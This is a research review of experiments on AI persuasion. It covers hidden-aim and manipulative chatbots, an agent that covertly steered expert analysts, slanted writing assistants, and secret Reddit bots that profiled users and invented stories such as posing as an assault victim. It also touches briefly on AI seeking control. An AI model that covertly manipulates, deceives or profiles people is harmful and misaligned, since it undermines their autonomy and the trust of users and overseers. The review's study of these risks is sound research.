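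In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, the kind of persuasion where an advantage would matter most. They complained that in most tests of AI persuasion, participants who are persuaded lose nothing, or only a small sum that goes to charity, which people often give willingly anyway.

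The Save the Children experiment is a partial answer to this, because the AI got more money out of people than trained professionals did. But £1 for a children's charity is the kind of sacrifice that Narayanan and Kapoor discount. A better answer is that people who act against their interests usually don't realise it. Madoff's clients, for example, thought they were looking after their savings. A persuader doesn't need to overcome someone's self-interest if it can change what they believe would serve it, and AI is already good at changing beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people check more carefully when their savings are at stake, and the experiments so far can't show whether that would be enough.

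### Does it help to know what the AI is doing?

People might resist an AI better if they knew it was trying to persuade them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Just the Facts* (2026) on Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, 1,290 participants each described a theory they found convincing and rated their confidence that it was true. They then discussed it with an AI that argued against it, under one of several conditions.

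| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

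Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The researchers found no difference when they warned people about the AI's aim, but in each comparison they could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, which is more than half of the whole effect. Their results are consistent with the warning having made the AI anywhere from six points less persuasive to two points more persuasive.

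Short replies also worked at least as well as long ones, which is some evidence against the idea that persuasion depends only on volume. But the short replies still contained nearly 18 factual claims per conversation. In a second experiment, a single message written for the individual had most of the effect of a whole conversation. Perhaps a few relevant facts are enough when a belief rests on particular pieces of evidence that the AI can answer one by one.

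*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with 3,208 people, designed specifically to test warnings. Warnings about AI made political persuasion less effective, by 1.8 points in one estimate. The warned participants in the conspiracy experiment also changed their minds by about 1.8 points less than the others, but that experiment was far too small to confirm the difference. Although the two studies used different topics and measures, their results don't contradict each other, and a brief warning probably helps a little.

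More detailed knowledge may help much more than a general warning, as it did when Smith and colleagues disclosed an AI's tactics and hidden aims during the conversation. A general warning doesn't identify which sentence to be careful about or what the AI is trying to achieve. Labelling a message as AI-written seems to help even less. The research cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has found that such labels don't reduce persuasion.

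A warning might also have failed to help the people who believed in conspiracy theories because the AI was mostly giving them sound evidence. Evidence is no worse when the person offering it wants to convince you. By the definitions used here, this was rational persuasion, so anyone who resisted it would often have been making a mistake. This experiment therefore doesn't refute Susser and colleagues' claim that people can allow for an influence once they know about it, because these people had little reason to do so.

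Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, and that people are not inherently more resistant to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them. The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against conspiracy theories produced more large changes of mind than arguments for them, which also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. Later corrections undid the effect of the misleading arguments.

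The most effective protection came from the AI's side of the conversation. An instruction to give only accurate information made the AI far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. This is reassuring when companies want their chatbots to be honest, but someone who wanted to spread a false theory would leave out the instruction and choose a different model.

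### When the AI hides its aim

We can't infer from experiments on open persuasion how well hidden persuasion would work. Participants agreed to discuss a particular subject and gave their opinion immediately before and after, so they almost certainly knew what the conversation was about and remembered their original view. People who didn't know that anyone was trying to persuade them might be less guarded, which could make the effect larger. But an AI that slipped an occasional hint into a conversation about something else could not make 37 factual claims about a tax without giving itself away, so the effect could equally be smaller. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether anyone would sit through an openly persuasive conversation in daily life.

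Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer to testing hidden influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two health supplements. In the investment studies, for instance, they believed they were trying out a new AI investment platform. The researchers had secretly told the AI which option to promote. They also told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other not to deceive anyone. A third group saw no AI and read cards that favoured one option.

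The table shows how many people switched to the option that the AI or the cards supported, out of those who initially preferred the other option. The percentages are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden aim | AI with a hidden aim and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

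Gemini was much more persuasive than the cards about investments and moderately more persuasive about policy, but its results on health were inconsistent. The results also varied between countries, especially between India and the other two. Part of Gemini's advantage may come from conversation, since a chatbot, unlike a card, can answer questions about a fund. Akbulut and colleagues add that the health cards were unusually convincing, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

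Manipulative tactics made little difference outside the health studies. In the policy conversations, the AI used at least one such tactic in 30% of its replies when told to manipulate, compared with 9% when it had only the hidden aim, but the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. The AI tended to be less successful in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more successful in those where it blamed another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These counts are rough because another AI model identified the tactics, and it agreed with human judges only 57% of the time on difficult examples.

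After talking to the chatbot, participants rated on a five-point scale whether its main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. In the investment studies, where the AI changed the most minds, the average was 3.8, on the trusting side of the midpoint, whether or not the AI had instructions to manipulate. The average was lower in the health studies, at around 2.7 without those instructions and 3.0 with them. Participants there also found the chatbot repetitive and unhelpful, so they may have been bored rather than suspicious. The researchers did not ask people directly whether they thought the AI was steering them, but many investors seem to have believed that a chatbot with a secret preference was on their side. Only the comparison with the cards showed how much it had influenced them.

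The results involving money partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. After the conversation about investments, 60% of participants staked a small bonus on their chosen strategy, or 62% if the AI had used manipulative instructions, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. But the researchers found no reliable increase in how many people gave up part of their bonus for a political cause or a trial of a supplement. The sums were small, and the funds, campaigns and supplements were fictitious. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, so no experiment of this kind will test whether an AI could persuade people to give up their life savings.

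## Experts who took on their AI assistant's preferences

Most of the people in these experiments were members of the public with no training in the subject they discussed, and experts might be harder to steer. In October 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on 50 professional analysts, each of whom worked with an AI agent that favoured options chosen by a coin flip. The analysts chose what the agent favoured 86% of the time, and about half of them later described the result as more their own than the agent's. The experiment is strong evidence that an AI can determine experts' decisions, but weaker evidence that the experts didn't notice its influence.

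### Four choices with no right answer

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that experts who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by asking analysts to evaluate an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members. Farms could choose whether to use the service, and the analysts had to recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

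The farms that signed up may already have been better managed, so their success wouldn't prove that the advice worked. All 50 analysts had experience with causal inference, the statistical methods for dealing with this kind of problem. They did the work with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs.

Each analyst had to make four decisions about method. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) describes the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

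| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By their level of productivity after adjusting for other differences, or by how much it changed over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those using the service | 81% |

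A good analyst could defend either option in each row. For example, if the service greatly helps the largest farms and does nothing for the rest, it would look like a success when farms are weighted by production and a failure when they are counted equally. Which is fairer depends on what the cooperative wants.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for that option, not to misrepresent the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

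### Why flip a coin?

If analysts agreed with an AI 86% of the time in their ordinary work, that would prove very little about its influence, because the AI learned from the same textbooks and they might have reached the same conclusions anyway. The coin flip rules this out because its result doesn't depend on the farms or the analysts.

Imagine that 70% of analysts, left alone, would measure yield per hectare. When the coin makes the agent favour that option, 70% of them agree with it by coincidence. When the coin makes it favour the other option, 30% do. The average is 50%, and it would be 50% whatever the analysts preferred. If a share p of them would choose the first option unaided, the expected agreement is

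½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

Anything well above 50% must therefore come from the agent. The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how many decisions the agent settled. Let s be the share of decisions in which the analyst simply ends up wherever the agent points. The remaining decisions agree with the agent half the time by coincidence, so

s + ½(1 − s) = 0.86, which gives s = 0.72.

So, assuming that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the analyst would have chosen the other option in nearly three out of four decisions if the coin had landed the other way. This proportion matches the 72-percentage-point effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report.

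Some analysts said which option they preferred before the agent argued for one. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that when the agent disagreed with them, 60% changed their minds, compared with 6% when it agreed. Since so few changed their minds without opposition, the agent caused almost all of the reversals.

The researchers suggest asking experts for their own view before the agent gives its opinion, but these figures imply that this would help only a little. Because of the coin flip, the agent disagreed with an analyst's stated view about half the time, so analysts who had stated one ended up on the agent's side in roughly 77% of cases (the average of 60% and 94%). That is lower than 86% but still far above 50%. People who state a view early may also hold it more firmly than others do.

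The experiment covered one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers made the agent's preferences stronger than usual so they could measure the effect. An agent that mentioned its preference in passing would probably have less influence.

### The final recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent would favour extending the service or ending it. The agent's preference had much less effect here. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service.

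That difference could be chance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value of 0.037 before the researchers adjusted for the analysts' characteristics and 0.069 in their main analysis, compared with the usual threshold of 0.05. Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only chance results in the direction the researchers expected. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them. The experiment was too small to settle the matter, because with about 25 analysts on each side, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more nearly half the time.

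The researchers attribute the weaker effect to the analysts having less room for opinion, since they now had an estimate of how much the service helped and a threshold to compare it with. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions, which the agent had already influenced. Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the agent's preferences on the analytical decisions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, so the figure may not hold up. If it does, an AI could shape an expert's conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing the technical choices that lead to it.

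### Did the analysts notice?

The analysts knew they were working with an AI and could see that it was recommending, say, yield per hectare. They didn't know that a coin flip had decided whether it would recommend that or the opposite, and in that sense they were wrong about its aim. They seem to have kept track of their own decisions, because they recalled most of them accurately afterwards.

The experts may not have known why they decided as they did. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. In the survey afterwards, 52% said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

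Those numbers have a more ordinary explanation than analysts mistaking the agent's thinking for their own. People who justify a decision usually give their reasons without saying where they came across them. An analyst who writes that yield per hectare is easier to compare between farms needn't add who said so first. Some may also have known they were going along with the agent to finish the job. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

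The answers to the ownership question are also weaker evidence of unnoticed influence than they seem. The question was about the final recommendation, on which the agent had the least direct effect, so some of the 52% who said it was more their own may have been right. Almost half of those who answered did not say this.

Obozrevatel reports, however, that the agent influenced analysts who felt the recommendation was their own about as much as those who gave the agent most of the credit. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

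### Was it manipulation?

The agent gave true reasons to people who were well qualified to judge them, and neither option was a mistake. TecnoAndroid argues that following convincing, methodologically sound reasoning doesn't in itself mean giving up intellectual independence. Relying on the agent may even have been sensible. Three of the 50 analysts made serious errors of method, compared with six of 11 others who chose to work without AI. But as Mediafax notes, those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors.

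Klenk's manipulator doesn't care whether the target sees any reasons, but this agent had to give honest ones. Susser and colleagues could more easily call it manipulation, because the influence was deliberate and the analysts didn't know about the coin. It is debatable, though, whether readily accepting a competent colleague's suggestion counts as a vulnerability.

The case is uncomfortable because the agent left out the other side. A barrister also uses true facts to argue for whoever hires her, but the court knows this and hears from her opponent. The analysts heard only one side and thought they were getting advice. They could assess every argument the agent made, but equally good arguments for the other option would apparently have moved them just as far the other way, which would mean that the coin settled the matter rather than the reasons.

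By the definitions used here, this was covert influence but probably not manipulation. The analysts could have thought of the missing arguments themselves, since they routinely make choices like these.

An experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, published in September 2026, is a clearer case of manipulation. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people asked an AI adviser about everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or what to do after a fight with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three worse ones, and some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse one. These advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by about five to eight. In the financial problems, 79% to 87% of people still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. The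 lower ratings may mean that a few people sensed something was wrong.

Honest one-sided advice could still do more damage than this if enough people relied on it. In Anthropic's experiment, the coin flips sent different analysts in different directions, so any errors of judgement would partly cancel out. In ordinary use, a model's preferences come from its training, and every team that uses it gets the same ones. Twenty teams might then reach the same conclusion about a drug or a school reform and take their agreement as confirmation, even though they had all relied on the same model. The researchers are particularly concerned about AI safety research, where people already use AI agents to run experiments and analyse the results, and where human judgement is meant to be an independent check.

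They suggest that agents should present the strongest case for each option. This would supply the missing arguments, as long as the agent presented both sides equally well.

### Writing assistants with a slant

An AI can influence people without giving them advice. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set up the assistant to favour one side, but the writers could ignore its suggestions.

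People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good for society. An assistant with the opposite slant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, the writers' own opinions had also shifted towards their assistant's view.

Most participants thought the assistant was balanced. About three in ten noticed that it was one-sided when it disagreed with their own opinion, but only about one in ten noticed when it agreed. An assistant that already agrees with someone also has less of their opinion to change.

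Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two more experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including standardised tests in schools and the death penalty. Again, people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't realise that it was biased or that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach detectably reduced the effect.

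The running disclosure that Smith and colleagues tested worked far better. Someone who learns of the bias only afterwards has already written the argument and may now agree with it.

The act of writing seems to help change people's views. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that people's attitudes changed less when they read arguments like the assistant's in a list than when the arguments appeared as suggestions while they wrote. Similarly, Irving Janis and Bert King reported in 1954 that students who gave a talk in favour of a position tended to move towards it more than students who only listened. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment also had to write a report defending their choices, which may have made the agent's arguments feel like their own, although the researchers didn't test this.

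These studies used short tasks on subjects that people constantly see argued from both sides. They measured attitudes soon after the writing, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. Someone who writes with the same assistant every day might be influenced repeatedly, or might learn to ignore it.

### Does expertise protect people?

IT之家 reports that none of the factors measured among the 50 analysts (research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI) reliably changed how much the agent influenced them. But with so few people, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. And because all 50 were experts, the experiment couldn't test whether expertise protects people.

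In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), by contrast, less experienced investors moved further towards an AI's investment advice than experts did. The study compared 152 participants who described themselves as beginners or intermediate investors with 88 who described themselves as advanced or expert. The less experienced group also felt more influenced by the advice, so in this case people's impression of the influence was roughly right. However, the experts trusted the AI's morals more, by 0.41 standard deviations. The comparison was exploratory, and some of the people who called themselves experts may not have been.

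Experience also partly protected radiologists from bad AI advice in a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

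Other research suggests that skill can even be a disadvantage. A column in The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer program that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the program. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the program may have drawn their attention away from cancers they would have seen without it.

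The same column describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking price on a house and asked people what the house was worth. The asking price influenced estate agents with several years of experience as much as it influenced students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents said they had relied on the house, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

Expertise seems to help most when there is a right answer that the expert has some chance of finding herself. A radiologist can look at the image again and see that the AI's suggestion doesn't fit. The analysts had no such error to find, because both options were sound. An AI that wanted to steer experts could therefore do so most easily where several answers are defensible, and it would never need to say anything false.

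People without expertise may follow an AI even when it is plainly wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments that Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro released in July 2026. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The researchers gave some of them deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Those people answered more questions, but their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

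### Worse bargains that people didn't notice

People can also lose out to a more capable AI without anyone influencing what they think. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market the company set up in December 2025 for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Each employee had $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then did all the haggling without checking with the people they represented.

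The researchers ran four versions of the same market. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one version led to real exchanges, and the employees didn't know which until afterwards.

People represented by Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One employee's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented her and $65 when Opus did. The researchers detected no effect from telling an agent to bargain aggressively, so a better instruction would probably not have made up for a weaker model.

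The employees then looked at the results of all four markets without knowing which model had represented them in each. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less clear. The 17 to 11 split in favor of Opus could easily be chance, but it could also mean that some people did notice. To rule out chance by the usual standard, the researchers would have needed at least 20 of the 28 to prefer Opus. The participants were also volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made both models.

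The employees with the weaker model were at a disadvantage without noticing, but nobody changed their minds about what a bike was worth. Because AI models did the bargaining, none of the ways people overlook an influence applies here. Still, the experiment varied the capability gap directly, which few of the others did, and the side with the better model gained. Learning to resist persuasion would not have helped the bike's owner. Outside an experiment, she would have sold the bike only once and had no second price to compare with the $38.

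## Hidden AI persuasion in everyday settings

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the subject and had people spend time with an AI on it. In daily life, people choose what to talk about and can stop whenever they like. Two field experiments tested hidden AI persuasion under conditions closer to daily life. On the discussion site Reddit, AI accounts reportedly changed minds more often than nearly all human users. In a later experiment, a slanted chatbot hardly changed its users' views over eight weeks. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Reddit users had asked for an argument.

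### Bots on a debating forum

People on r/changemyview, a section of Reddit, post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. The forum had 3.8 million members in April 2025, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Its rules forbid undisclosed AI, but researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025.

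*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the accounts worked. For each post, the software drafted sixteen replies, an AI judge compared them in a tournament, and the winner was posted after a random delay. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier writing. Other replies came from a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had already changed minds on the forum. The researchers running the accounts told at least some of the bots to disregard ethics.

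One bot posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed had an AI model label the 1,532 comments that later became public. If its labels are right, 65% of the comments claimed personal experience, which the bots had invented, and 75% appealed to outside sources, such as studies or laws. Most human counterarguments on the forum don't claim any authority.

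Inventing an assault was manipulation as well as covert influence. Readers can't check a stranger's account of an assault the way they can check a cited study, and they may feel it would be cruel to question it.

### How the researchers counted changed minds

When a comment changes or seriously challenges a poster's view, the poster can award its writer a "delta". The bots posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They were reportedly three to six times more persuasive than people, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a review for the research organisation Forethought, puts the bots at the 98th percentile of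 the forum's users.

These figures need more caution than most in this field. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), so the study never went through a journal's checks. The comparison with people was also uneven. Ordinary users write when they feel like it, often in a hurry, whereas each bot comment had been chosen over fifteen others and was typically 226 words long. A fair test would have randomly assigned posts to bots or to people who were also trying hard to persuade. Some forum members also asked how the researchers knew that the posters were human.

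OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-4o on the same kind of arguments without posting them, and paid raters placed it at about the 78th percentile. Linch thinks the higher live score suggests that laboratory tests underestimate what models can do. That may be true, but the raters judged the quality of an argument, while the posters reported that it had affected them. The live bots could also invent personal histories to suit the reader.

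The posters knew that strangers would try to change their minds, because that is what the forum is for. They didn't know that the stranger was a machine, that its story was false or that it might have profiled them. In the terms used for the couple choosing a car, they knew the speaker's aim but were wrong about who the speaker was. Posters award a delta publicly when they notice that they have changed their minds, so the experiment didn't measure how often they changed their minds without noticing.

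### How the experiment came to light

Nobody in the community reported the bots while they were active, according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (2025). Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, which means the filters hid the accounts' comments from other people without telling whoever ran them. But spam filters react to how an account behaves, and neither the moderators nor the users learned from the bans that an AI had been arguing with them.

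The forum's users found out because the researchers disclosed the experiment, which a marketing firm or an intelligence agency would have had no reason to do. The team wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. By then, the first people to encounter the bots had gone more than five months without knowing what they were.

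Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers argued that the value of understanding AI persuasion justified the experiment. The moderators replied that they did not oppose research and had helped more than a dozen teams. They considered OpenAI's test acceptable because it used an offline copy of the forum.

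The moderators' complaint was fair, because users had agreed to argue with strangers, not to have a machine profile them or tell them invented stories of abuse. After this reaction, a university is unlikely to approve a repeat with a better comparison group. Linch thinks the study's ethical failings make it more informative in one respect, because anyone using AI to persuade people for illegitimate ends would also behave unethically.

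### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The second experiment had a control group, which the Reddit study lacked. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

| Group | What happened | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) |
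|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion | For eight weeks, a custom chatbot argued against the person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally | 0.034 | 1 |
| Open persuasion | An unmodified chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |
| Control | An unmodified chatbot | – | – |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Kalla argues that this is because chatbots can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Survey experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to a persuasive conversation, so they probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies.

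The small average has at least two possible causes, which would mean very different things for the claim about superintelligence. It depends on how many people ever raised the policy and on how far the chatbot moved those who did:

average shift = share of people exposed × average shift among them.

The average effect of 0.034 could mean that few participants discussed the policy with the chatbot, or that hidden arguments were much less persuasive than open ones. If hidden arguments work as well as open ones, which had an effect of 0.36, only about 9% of participants (0.034 / 0.36) would need to have discussed the policy to produce that average. If everyone discussed it, hidden arguments had about a tenth of the effect of open ones.

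Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟* describes a Rutgers University study of nearly four million conversations from about 74,000 Americans. Of the conversations that could be analysed, 22% were about health. A chatbot has little reason to bring up a political issue such as tariffs when someone asks about a rash or a sleepless baby.

For everyday politics, the average is the right figure in either case, because a chatbot can't change a vote if it never gets to make its argument. The average matters less for a system that could steer conversations towards its subject. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. A more capable one might move from a question about moving house to rents, and then to rent control, although users would be more likely to notice if it kept returning to the same subject.

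The small effect could also be due entirely to chance. With about 1,050 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations, so the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to about 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that range. But even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of the open conversation, so chance does not explain the difference between the two groups.

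But timing probably exaggerates the contrast. The open conversation came last, and studies of this kind usually measure opinions straight afterwards, by which time some of the hidden arguments would have been weeks old. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. At that rate, 0.36 would shrink to about 0.14, still four times the hidden effect. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, only about 15% of the effect remained after five to ten months, which would reduce 0.36 to about 0.05.

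Hiding its aim probably didn't make the chatbot less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and disclosing its persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Even the people who saw no disclosure knew that the conversation came from a campaign for the policy, so the study compares an explicit statement of the aim with a strong hint, not with full concealment. However, a slanted chatbot in everyday use can't present as many facts for its side as an openly persuasive one can.

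The small effect doesn't show that people failed to notice the slant. Some of Kalla's participants may have noticed it and held more firmly to their views, which would lower the average effect, while others may have paid no attention to a remark about a policy they didn't care about.

Hidden influence seems to be much stronger when it concerns what a person has asked for help with. Anthropic's analysts asked their agent about the decisions it was slanting, and they mostly followed its advice. Kalla's result is reassuring about a chatbot that slips politics into other conversations, but not about one that favours a particular pension fund when somebody asks which to choose.

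### Where are the effects?

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong eight days before Kalla's paper appeared, addresses the same puzzle. Tadepalli accepts that AI is extremely persuasive in studies. One study he cites tested chatbots during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American part, conversations that typically lasted six minutes moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use such a persuader, we should be able to see it working, but that we can't.

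He thinks the gap matters beyond elections. AI has improved quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, but nobody knows how far that progress carries over to vaguer tasks. Persuasion is one of the few vague tasks where people can compare test scores with real events. If the scores are a poor guide for persuasion, they may also be a poor guide for other vague tasks, such as AI research.

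Linch reaches a similar view with more hesitation. He guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of an average person and an average professional, such as a salesman or a diplomat. The experiments suggest it is at the top of that range or higher, but he gives more weight to his overall impression of what AI has done in the world.

The disagreement with the laboratory studies is partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes seizing attention, building relationships, inventing ideologies and deceiving people. By his measure, an AI that can't get a stranger to answer a text message is a mediocre persuader, even if it does brilliantly in the laboratory, beating a champion debater when listeners are paid to stay. His measure suits the claim about superintelligence better, because a machine trying to take control would have to find its own audience.

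Linch's evidence is weaker than his definition. In October he relied on an overall impression of the world, which reflects influence that people notice. Successful hidden influence would look much like no influence at all, and the Zurich bots argued on a large public forum for four months without being noticed. Kalla's experiment supports Linch's scepticism better than that impression does.

The gap may exist because AI lacks some skill that laboratory tests don't require. If so, the gap is little reassurance about more capable systems, which might acquire that skill. Other explanations have less to do with skill.

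### Attention

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is harder. Studies tend to miss this because most of them impose the conversation on people, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026).

The American midterm campaigns of 2026 give an idea of how hard it is to persuade voters with AI text messages. CBS News followed Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign used an AI to text voters. Its 23,000 texts led to about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. Vector Political, a firm that runs such agents for Democrats, reported 35,000 conversations from more than 3 million texts, or about 1.2%. If Parsi's conversations had worked as well as the open one in Kalla's experiment, they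 would have changed the answers of 21 in every 100 people who replied, or about 84 of the 400. A person's vote is usually harder to change than their answer to a policy question.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Most of the AI cost comes from reaching people, because the conversation itself is nearly free.

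Attention also explains why the two field experiments had such different results. The Reddit posters had chosen a subject, written about it and asked for replies, so the bots started with the attention and interest that Parsi's texts lacked. Kalla's chatbot also had people's attention, but they were mostly using the chatbot for something else.

Greater capability would only partly weaken this explanation. A more capable system could write a better opening line, but people would still have limited time, and rival campaigns could use equally capable systems. The system would gain more attention by being useful. People who ask an assistant about their work, health and money every day give it more attention than any canvasser gets, and a company can achieve that with a good product and no skill at persuasion. Vector Political says that 10% to 20% of the people who answer its texts stay in the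 conversation for at least an hour. The firm sells the service and may be reporting its best results, but the figure suggests that some people will talk to a machine at length once they have started.

### Competing messages

In a laboratory conversation, participants hear only one side for fifteen minutes. Voters hear from both sides, which may be why Kalla and Broockman found so little effect from general-election campaigns. All three groups in the eight-week experiment were exposed to the same news, which could have reduced or erased a real difference between them but couldn't have created a false one.

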